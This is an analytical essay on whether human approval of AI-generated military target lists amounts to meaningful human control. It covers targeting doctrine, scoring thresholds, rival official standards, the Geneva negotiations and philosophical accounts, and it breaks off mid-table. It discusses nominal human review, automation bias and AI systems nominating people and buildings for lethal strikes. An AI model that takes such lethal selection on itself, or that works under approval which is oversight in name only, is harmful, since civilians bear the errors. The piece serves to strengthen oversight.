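# Meaningful human control over AI-generated target lists: what it requires and how it is tested

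## How a target list is made and approved

Targeting is the work by which an armed force chooses what to attack and how. Its main written product is the target list, a set of people, places or objects proposed for attack, each called an entry. Armed forces have used computers for parts of this work for decades, but newer software learns patterns from large amounts of data and proposes entries itself. Forces can also now strike listed targets very fast. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

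US commanders have repeatedly assured the public that people will continue to make the final decision to strike, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard, first proposed for autonomous weapons, that requires human involvement in the use of force to be substantial and not merely formal. Whether an approval meets this standard depends a good deal on what has happened to an entry on the target list before the approver sees it.

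### From suspicion to strike

*JP 3-60* (2018), the joint targeting doctrine of the US armed forces, gives a detailed public account of the procedure. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reading of internal documents. The Pentagon has not released the text. NATO's *AJP-3.9* (November 2021) follows the same six-phase cycle, in which the commander sets objectives, staff develop targets, specialists match weapons to them, the commander decides, units carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the result. The phases overlap in practice.

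In an invented example, analysts suspect that a warehouse outside a town holds rockets, because aerial photographs show lorries arriving at night and someone mentions a delivery in an intercepted call. An analyst opens an electronic folder for the warehouse in the regional command's database of possible targets. The folder will hold the intelligence, the legal notes and later the plans for the strike. During target development, analysts establish what the warehouse does for the enemy, exactly where it is and which part of it matters. At first the warehouse is only a nomination. Once its folder meets the command's quality standards, it moves to the candidate target list, whose entries nobody has yet validated.

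The next step is vetting, in which intelligence agencies check whether the warehouse is what the folder describes. This step is optional in US doctrine. The commander asks for it when the risk of a mistake is high or when civilians may also use the place. *JP 3-60* advises against vetting every target because this would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. The agencies' doubts about a target do not bind the commander. NATO's nearest equivalent is quality control, in which intelligence staff assess the accuracy of the material and report to whoever validates the target.

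During validation, a board checks that the entry serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may use force. In NATO, the commander or a delegate chairs the board, supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff, and the board also checks that the sources are credible. The lawyer advises the commander, who remains responsible. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if there are limits on how or when the force may attack it.

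Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. *JP 3-60* does not classify it as a target list because the places on it are not targets. The list can safeguard only places that somebody has recorded.

Specialists then choose a weapon and an aimpoint, and trained staff estimate the collateral damage, meaning the expected harm to civilians and their property. The estimate informs the decision, but *JP 3-60* rules out authorising a strike by numbers alone. If the expected harm exceeds set criteria, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

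The air, land and naval components then nominate targets for a coming period, and staff merge the nominations into one draft, the joint integrated prioritized target list. If the draft has more targets than the force can strike, the staff draw a cut line through it. The commander approves the draft, rejects it or approves it with changes, normally after a briefing that summarises the plan. The commander therefore decides on a whole list, in which the warehouse is one line. In NATO the approved list is a formal order to attack. *JP 3-60* also reminds commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target can make the rest of a list ineffective. This is sound military reasoning, but it also gives commanders a reason to leave targets on the list.

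A reviewer is anyone who can pass or reject an entry along this route, whether analyst, lawyer or commander. The commander who signs probably knows less about the warehouse than any other reviewer, and the analyst who built the folder probably knows the most. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that intelligence personnel do about 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting, and the commander's approval depends on that work. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) notes that the Joint Chiefs' manual on target development warns in bold type that a lack of diligence in target development can do strategic damage.

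Checking continues after approval. Before the attack, somebody must positively identify the target, which NATO defines as reasonable certainty, about both function and location, that it is a valid military objective. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a valid military objective, the unit should cancel the attack. Afterwards, analysts estimate the damage and recommend whether to strike again, and NATO's doctrine calls for a mechanism to track civilian casualties.

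### When the target appears during operations

The warehouse went through deliberate targeting. Suppose that at noon, with the day's plan already running, a lorry carrying a rocket launcher drives out of its gate. The force then uses dynamic targeting, a compressed sequence in which it must find, fix, track, target, engage and assess the lorry, usually within the current 24 hours. The choice between deliberate and dynamic targeting depends on whether there is time to put the target into a plan. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* calls it a mistake to base the choice on whether the target is a building or a vehicle.

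Some of these targets are new, and staff must evaluate them from scratch. Others have been on a target list for some time and have only now become reachable. For both, *JP 3-60* calls for the same general standard of diligence as in deliberate targeting, while accepting that staff may know the target in less detail. The list therefore matters even in a fast engagement, because a reviewer with a few minutes will rely on whatever the folder already contains, which a person or program may have put there months earlier.

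### Where software enters

Software can now take part in almost every phase of targeting. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, lists tasks that include fusing intelligence, spotting and tracking objects and people, matching weapons to targets, estimating collateral damage and assessing the results of a strike. The same system may therefore give a reviewer both the proposed entry and much of the evidence for checking it. The reviewer's options for dealing with this depend on the kind of output.

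The simplest output is an object detected in an image. The Pentagon's Project Maven began with this task in 2017 because US drones had gathered more video than people could watch. The footage exceeded 4 million hours by 2019, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. The software marks a shape and labels it, for example as a launcher. A reviewer can look at the same image and disagree with the label, but the image is less useful for judging what happens inside a building.

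Buildings drawn from a database are harder to check by eye, because the software proposes them based on what several records suggest in combination. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Israel's Gospel system as processing drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to propose buildings and other structures. Even a sharp photograph of a building will not reveal that a record is old or was linked to the wrong address. The reviewer has to go back to the records or, better, find evidence from outside them.

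The last kind of output is a person with a score. Israel's Lavender system, known mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, ranks people by a score computed from data such as phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe an older American case, the National Security Agency's Skynet, which reportedly used records from Pakistan's mobile phone network to give high scores to suspected couriers of terrorist groups and low scores to civilians. Unlike a launcher, membership of an armed group can't be seen and has to be inferred from behaviour. The score measures how strongly the data point to it.

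### How a score becomes a list

Before a score can put anyone on a target list, someone must choose a threshold, the score above which the force treats the software's output as a target. An invented example shows the effects of this choice.

Imagine a district of 100,000 adults, 1,000 of whom belong to an armed group. Analysts give the software the records of some people they believe to be members. The program finds what these records have in common and scores every adult in the district from 0 to 100 by resemblance. Members tend to score high, but so do some taxi drivers, relatives of members and aid workers, who also make many calls and move around a lot. Three possible thresholds give three lists:

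| Threshold | Members on the list | Others on the list | Length of list | Share of entries that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 500 | 50 | 550 | 9% |
| 80 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 70 | 850 | 1,500 | 2,350 | 64% |

Lowering the threshold can never shorten the list, since everyone who scored above 90 also scored above 70. It also adds errors, and if the score is useful, each step down adds a larger share of non-members than the one before, because members are rarer among people with lower scores. The step from 90 to 80 adds 200 members and 250 non-members. The step from 80 to 70 adds 150 members and 1,200 non-members, so nearly nine in ten of the new entries are wrong.

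The bottom row deserves a second look, because by one measure the software is still doing well there. It has flagged 1,500 of the district's 99,000 non-members, which is 1.5 percent, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that it clears more than 98 percent of them. Yet almost two entries in three are wrong, simply because non-members outnumber members 99 to 1. In general, if *p* is the share of members in the population, *t* the share of members who score above the threshold and *f* the share of non-members who do, then

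share of wrong entries = (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pt*].

When *p* is small, even a tiny *f* can fill a list with mistakes.

The commander in this district will want more targets if the force has weapons to spare, and the quickest way to get them is to lower the threshold. The reviewers then have over four times as many entries to check as at a threshold of 90, and far more of them should be rejected. Before any reviewer opens a folder, whoever lowered the threshold has already exercised a kind of control over who may die. The table also makes the task look easier than it is in war, because it assumes that somebody knows who the 1,000 members are. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) raises the further concern that armed forces will treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment. A score of 85 indicates how closely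 someone resembles other people, which does not settle the legal question of whether that person is a lawful target.

### Between decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the decision to attack to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons are not new. Wood and colleagues give the example of the Israeli Harpy, which finds and attacks radar stations.

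A software-generated target list that a person approves counts as decision support, but it fits the category poorly. An autonomous weapon both selects and attacks targets, and people did both under the old procedure. With the list, software does much of the selecting and a person authorises the attack. For this reason, Wood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of decision-support program. Programs that translate intercepted calls or sort images take over some of the analyst's labour, whereas programs that nominate targets allow people to hand over the choice of who might live or die. They concede that the first kind can make exactly the same mistakes, with the same severity. The difference is that a target nomination is a more direct step towards killing someone than a translation or a sorted image.

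The classification depends as much on the approver's conduct as on the software. If the approver passes every entry, the force strikes roughly what an autonomous weapon with the same program would have struck, only later. Requiring approval still has advantages, because an approver who passes everything today can stop tomorrow and a commander who signs is answerable for the strike, but neither protects a civilian who is wrongly on today's list.

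US rules have treated the two categories separately. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons. The House Armed Services Committee proposed extending it to mission planning and target selection in its version of the 2027 defence bill. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that the White House has also ordered a review and update of the directive within 90 days, in a memorandum meant to accelerate military use of AI.

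### In the loop and on the loop

Officials and engineers often describe the human role in these arrangements as "in the loop" or "on the loop". A person is in the loop when the system cannot go ahead until that person acts, for example by approving an entry. A person is on the loop when the system goes ahead by itself while the person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, the strike takes place only in the second arrangement.

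Existing US rules have humans initiate actions, but the revised doctrine foresees a possible transition to systems in which AI initiates them, according to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Bloomberg report. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs described the revision as the result of years of study. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a vendor's blog post, describes the move from approving strikes to monitoring them with a veto as having already happened. Sputnik's summary supports only a possible future change, and outsiders cannot settle the matter while the doctrine remains unpublished.

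Either phrase, though, describes only the person's position. Two officers might each have to approve the warehouse before anyone can attack it. One opens the folder, notices that the newest photograph is eight months old and asks for another, while the other sees a green marker on the screen and clicks. Both are in the loop, but an officer on the loop who watches closely and stops bad strikes may well do more than the second. Nadibaidze and colleagues, drawing on research into autonomy in weapons, conclude that neither position ensures that the person contributes anything of substance to the decision. They add that several people and several programs usually handle each decision, so it may be unclear which human the phrase refers to.

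The second officer's click is nominal review, meaning approval that is recorded but could not, or in practice does not, change the outcome. The record of the strike may look the same whether the review was nominal or real, with a name, a time and an authorisation. What must the approver do for the approval to count?

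## Meaningful human control and the rival official standards

Campaigners coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for weapons that would need no human approval to attack. The British campaign group Article 36 began circulating it in April 2013 in a critique of British policy on autonomous weapons. Ministers had promised that humans would always control the country's weapons. The group replied that the promise meant little without a definition of control, and it called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The focus on individual attacks matters for target lists because a commander can approve strikes on eighty buildings in a single decision.

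### What the phrase was supposed to require

In an early memorandum to diplomats, Article 36 set three conditions. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a specific object, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that area. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

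Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, defined the phrase in a way that armed forces could accept more easily. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons. Their *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) also sets three conditions. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. They must have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. The weapon must be designed and tested, and its operators trained, to ensure effective control over its use. Horowitz and Scharre caution against a standard so strict that weapons in ordinary use would fail it.

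In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button because a computer indicates they should, without understanding what is happening, does not supply that control. They therefore ask for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, and for users to have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. They also require timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time, and accountability to a certain standard.

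All three sets of conditions require an informed person, but they differ over how much that person must know about the software. Suppose a program puts a man on a target list, and a reviewer confirms from a surveillance team's report that he commands a rocket unit. Under Horowitz and Scharre's conditions, the reviewer may well have done enough, since the reviewer needs only enough information to ensure the strike is lawful. Article 36 would also want the reviewer to know why the program picked the man, and Roff and Moyes would want the program to be transparent enough to show why. This extra knowledge takes time to acquire and adds little when the surveillance report is good, but it helps a lot when other evidence is weak, because a reviewer who learns that the program's score is based on a phone that changed hands last month can discount it.

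### Choosing, approving and vetoing

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, looked at how a person and a program divide the task. *Staying in the Loop* (2016) sets out five levels of supervisory control:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. The program provides a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
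3. The program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. The program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. The program selects a target and starts the attack without human involvement.

Sharkey's definition of deliberation is demanding. When starting a specific attack, the commander must be fully aware of the context and situation in the target area, and able to notice and react to any changes since the attack was planned. The commander must think actively about the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm the attack may cause. The commander must also have a quick way to suspend or abort the attack.

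Sharkey accepts choosing from a list only if the person deliberates in this way and is free to conclude that none of the suggestions is a permissible target. Ranked lists are a particular worry because people under pressure tend to take whatever is at the top. Sharkey rejects mere approval of a program's selection, citing experiments in which people working this way accepted the computer's answer and stopped looking for contrary evidence. A time-limited veto is worse still, since it leaves no room for doubt and the attack goes ahead unless someone objects.

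US doctrine allows a commander to reject or change a draft target list, so the commander is formally choosing targets. But if the draft contains eighty validated buildings in order of priority and the briefing lasts ten minutes, the commander is in practice approving them. A force can move from choosing to approving without changing its software, just by lengthening the list or bringing forward the deadline. Approving can also involve better deliberation than choosing, which is a weakness in Sharkey's scheme. A reviewer with a single proposal, an afternoon to consider it and access to fresh photographs may deliberate far better than someone who picks from twenty options in a minute.

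### The official formulas

Governments have written their own versions, and the differences are in the small words.

| Text | Key words | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems |
| UK Ministry of Defence policy (2022) | "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" | AI-enabled weapons, throughout their life |
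| NATO principles (2021) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | All military uses of AI |
| Geneva draft (December 2025) | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Lethal autonomous weapons |

The American standard comes from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build weapons "to allow" commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement, so a weapon can comply even if its operator exercises hardly any judgement. A separate provision, as the Department summarises it, requires anyone who authorises or directs the use of these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Someone approving eighty buildings as targets would therefore have to be careful and follow the law, but the text sets no minimum time or evidence.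 US diplomats have defended the word "appropriate" by arguing that no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the required judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not mean manual control of it.

This wording may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask about any revision that would shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). In late September, after the deadline had passed, the Pentagon had still not released new guidelines, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN* (Yu, 2026), a South Korean broadcaster's summary of a Washington Post report.

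Britain kept the word "meaningful" but attached it to "involvement", which is weaker than control. Under the 2022 policy, involvement could mean real-time supervision or control through a system's operating parameters. With the second option there might be no list to approve, and it allows British plans to involve a human only by exception. NATO calls for judgement and care in its principles without specifying whose, and adds that clear human responsibility must apply. For an approver, this amounts to being answerable for the strikes. Yet NATO's is the only formula in the table that plainly covers a program that only recommends targets.

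### The Geneva text

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons and decides by consensus. A group of governmental experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements for a possible new agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, goes further than the national formulas because it lists measures by which states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control":

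- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, in particular for the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, with due regard for ethics.
- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including through limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon undertakes autonomously.
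- The system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- States confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The draft also calls for realistic testing, training in what the system can and can't do, and measures against automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequately weighing other evidence.

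If these measures applied to the commander with eighty buildings, a human would have to make a legal assessment that covered how the software selected the buildings. The measures would limit the number of strikes and prevent the software from lowering its own threshold to fill the list. The approver would also need to have learned how such lists go wrong. The draft has no rule on time per entry, but an auditor could check most of the other requirements.

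The group adopted its report on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, without much of this detail. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) credits the final version with affirming that the law requires human control and judgement, but notes that it lost references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last four are close to what Roff and Moyes had asked of the technology ten years earlier. Yu reports that, according to the Washington Post's anonymous sources, negotiators also removed a requirement for human review before an attack on military targets selected by AI. That requirement was the closest the drafts came to a rule for target lists.

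Smaller edits move the text in the same direction. The December draft required states to ensure that the chain of command and the operators understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised paragraph would ensure only that these things can be understood. This resembles the American "to allow", since the duty in both is to make good judgement possible. The word order also changed, and by the last evening delegates were referring to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to apply "human" to both nouns. If it applies only to "judgment", a government could argue that a machine may exercise the control.

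### Whether vagueness helps

Moyes has defended "meaningful" as a deliberate choice. "Appropriate" ties the standard to circumstances and "effective" to results, whereas "meaningful" suggests that the person's part must have some human significance beyond an administrative step. On this view, the phrase sets the topic for negotiations that will define it. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof accepted that the lack of a definition had helped the phrase win support. But it also allowed states to endorse incompatible things, so Crootof proposed that the existing law of war should set a minimum for any interpretation. Philosophers have since tried to define the phrase through the ideas of tracking, which concerns the reasons behind a decision, and tracing, which concerns the people answerable for it.

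Each side of this dispute can find support in the September report. States as far apart as Austria and Russia accepted its text. But before it was adopted, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript of that evening's session. The following week, Russia called human control an important element of compliance with the law and added that states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same conference, Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches" that could undermine the law.

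The vague wording did make agreement possible, but an approver can hardly fail a standard whose forms each state decides for itself. Any officer can maintain that the judgement exercised over eighty buildings was appropriate in the context, whereas a limit of twenty strikes leaves no room for that argument. Loose general terms would do little harm if the measures under them stayed firm, but the September text weakened those measures most.

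Crootof's minimum ties everything to legal compliance, which also has a drawback. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, warns that a focus on compliance may downplay meaningful human control. Compliance does not guarantee such control, because every entry on a program's list might be lawful even if the person who signs it understands none of them.

### Do these standards reach target lists?

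All of these texts except NATO's principles concern weapons, and a program that runs on a server and proposes buildings as targets does not itself fire anything. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems. It mentions functions such as cueing potential targets to operators and prioritising them, but only as features of a semi-autonomous weapon whose operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, while semi-autonomous ones do not. Requiring an operator's click can therefore keep a weapon out of that review. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

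The Geneva definition is harder to interpret. Paragraph 25 of the September report covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that is "capable" of finding, choosing and lethally attacking a target without a human operator intervening. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari argues that "operating together" is looser. Under the old wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording might cover a network in which one sensor finds a candidate target, an analytical engine processes the data and a weapon receives the output. Sari adds that the word "capable", read literally, could cover components merely because they may feed into such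 a chain, and that states might then have to subject them to legal review as parts of a weapon. The chair maintained that "operating together" means the same as the old wording.

The chair also recorded how delegates had understood a related phrase in the paragraph, "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript, it means a grouping that the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular enemy formation. If people name only a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. An officer who orders strikes on all rocket stores in a district, and leaves the software to find and hit them, has not selected the targets. It is less clear whether an officer who signs a list of eighty stores that the software found has selected them. The signature is an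 intervention of some kind, but paragraph 25 does not specify how much thought an intervention needs.

Some campaigners would judge a weapon's autonomy by how much control people actually have over it. In 2012, *Losing Humanity*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, classed a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. By the same reasoning, a system that needs only nominal human approval should count as autonomous, because otherwise a state could escape any treaty by adding an approval button.

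Defenders of a narrow definition can reply that governments must classify a system before they buy or field it, when nobody yet knows how its operators will behave. Otherwise the same software could switch between autonomous weapon and decision-support system depending on how careful each shift was. They can add that careless approval may already breach the duties that the law of war places on attackers, so the remedy is to enforce those duties. This argument is convincing about individual shifts but much less so about design. If the interface lets one person approve eighty entries with one click, or the planned output exceeds what the planned staff could read, an inspector can see before the first strike that approval will be nominal. Just Security's examples also show that American practice already lets policy decide a system's category, so considering conduct would be less of a departure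 than defenders of the narrow definition assume.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that promotes the law of war, wants two rules that the September text lacks. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It proposes the restriction because a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time of the strike. If the rules covered target lists, a list of people ranked by score, like Lavender's, would break the first rule, and a list of houses and warehouses targeted because of their use would break the second. Both kinds of list fall outside the proposed rules if a human signs off on them, unless that approval is too perfunctory to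 count.

A contract dispute in the United States involved the same boundary. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with actions that Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented and coercive. Neither safeguard covered recommending targets for people to approve. The Washington Post reported, according to Yu's summary, that US forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

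Diplomats discuss decision support mostly outside the talks on autonomous weapons. Since 2023 they have taken up wider military uses of AI in the UN General Assembly, the Security Council and a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. SIPRI (2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute, suggests that states may be missing an opportunity to align these discussions with those on autonomous weapons.

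### Where the negotiations stand

Treaty supporters went into the November 2026 Review Conference, the convention's periodic meeting of all parties, with a majority. By early September, 76 states had backed negotiations on binding rules, 70 of them parties to the convention, according to Human Rights Watch. Their main reason is that the existing law of war was not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria also wants legal clarity, so that governments do not each apply their own interpretation. The ICRC adds that weapons that target people could spread to police forces, armed groups and terrorists.

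Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegation holds that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that such weapons can significantly reduce the harm done in war. The United States preferred voluntary, non-binding norms to treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the Washington Post that Washington takes this position when it wants to preserve military and technological superiority. American and Russian diplomats reportedly rewrote much of the text during the last 15 hours of the September talks. The State Department did not answer the Post's questions about the talks.

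The conference ended on 21 November after delegates weakened the proposed mandate overnight. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which is sympathetic to a treaty, follows the changes draft by draft. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon, this had become a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

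The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", Jurist reports, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can still block a binding protocol after the drafting is done.

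## When a human decision counts as control: the philosophical account

The Geneva texts leave open how much thought an approval needs before it counts as control. Philosophers have long worked on a similar question about ordinary life, namely what must be true of a decision for its maker to be responsible for the result. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its definition of meaningful human control on one answer to that question. Many later writers start from this definition, which has some surprising implications for target lists.

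### From responsibility to control

The argument is that people should stay in control of decisions to use force so that they remain morally responsible for them, so their control must be of a kind that makes it fair to hold them responsible. Pressing a button on cue is not enough, as Roff and Moyes also held. Real influence over the attack is not enough either if the person badly misjudges what the software can do.

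Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes, such as upbringing and brain chemistry. On this view, responsibility depends on how a decision comes about, not on a special power that only humans have, so handing part of a decision to a machine does not automatically remove it. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed two requirements. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason against acting would usually prevent the action. The process must also be the person's own, meaning that the person has taken responsibility for deciding that way. A person with agoraphobia who sees an injured stranger in the street but cannot go out to help fails the first requirement. A victim of brainwashing may meet the first but fails the second, because the process belongs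 to somebody else. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin do own the process, because they chose that method and are answerable for using it.

When a force attacks a warehouse on a target list, software, databases, analysts, lawyers and a commander all contribute to the decision. As the last step in their account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat all of these as one decision-making system and apply both requirements to it. They call responsiveness to reasons the tracking condition and ownership the tracing condition, and they consider both necessary for meaningful human control.

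### Tracking

A system tracks human moral reasons if its behaviour would change when those reasons change. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which people know something only if they would have believed otherwise had the facts been otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a soldier who uses some method to find out whether children are at a target. The method tracks the facts if two statements are true:

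- If children were present, the method would indicate that they were.
- If no children were present, the method would not indicate any.

A targeting system has to pass this kind of test twice. Its information about the site must stay accurate as the facts change, and its actions must respond to the moral reasons that people draw from those facts. Suppose the warehouse does hold rockets and the force destroys it. The system was tracking only if, had displaced families moved in the night before, someone or something would have noticed them and the news would have stopped the strike or at least reopened the decision.

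A good result is therefore weak evidence of tracking. One image classifier appeared to tell wolves from huskies very well, but it was relying on the snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A program that scores people by their phone use could fail in the same way. It would identify real fighters as long as they were the only people in the district who changed phones often, but once refugees there did the same, it would flag them too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not demand perfect reliability, but somebody has to decide how much is enough for a given purpose.

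### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects.

The word "tracing" comes from cases like drunk driving. At the moment of the crash, the driver is too drunk to control the car, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink. With a target list, responsibility may trace back to a different person, such as the officer who bought the software or the one who set the threshold.

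Tracing can fail even if everyone is competent at their own job. The programmers might know that their scores are unreliable for people with second-hand phones, but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders might know that they will answer for the strikes, but believe that the scores are dependable. Nobody then has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so on this account the system is out of control, even though no one meant any harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the purpose of tracing is to have somebody in the chain who is able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as to find a culprit afterwards.

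### Four properties that designers can check

An engineer can't do much with the instruction to track moral reasons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore derived four more practical properties from the two conditions. They illustrated them with self-driving cars and with software that scores job interviews. The hiring software is uncomfortably close to a target list, since the employer sets a passing score, the program lists everyone above it, and nobody gets an explanation of the scores. For a target list, the properties would mean roughly the following:

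1. The force states explicitly in which situations the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and the system stays within those limits. A force might allow the software to propose vehicles in open country but not people in their homes.
2. People and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. If analysts take "operative" to mean an armed fighter, while the software learned the word from records that include clerks, the property is missing.
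3. People have the ability and authority that their responsibility calls for.
4. Explicit links connect what the system does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Looking forward, those who make morally important decisions know at the time that they are doing so. Looking backward, an investigator can readily find the human decisions behind any outcome.

The property about ability and authority has a simple structure, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier research on human-machine systems:

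ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. That ability includes time and information as well as skill. A manager with the final word on hiring may still lack the ability to control the decision if they have signed off on the software's recommendations without taking part in the assessment.

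Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but do not claim that they are jointly sufficient. Each property is also a matter of degree, and the researchers leave how much is enough to be determined by studying the particular context. An inspector could use the list to show that a procedure is bad much more easily than to certify one as good.

### Three constructed cases

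Three invented cases show where the conditions agree with ordinary intuition and where they don't. Ordinary intuition here is only a guess at what most people would say.

| Case | Tracking | Tracing | Ordinary intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour per entry, no power to refuse | Fails, unless somebody else acts on what the reviewer finds | Points to whoever designed the procedure | No control |
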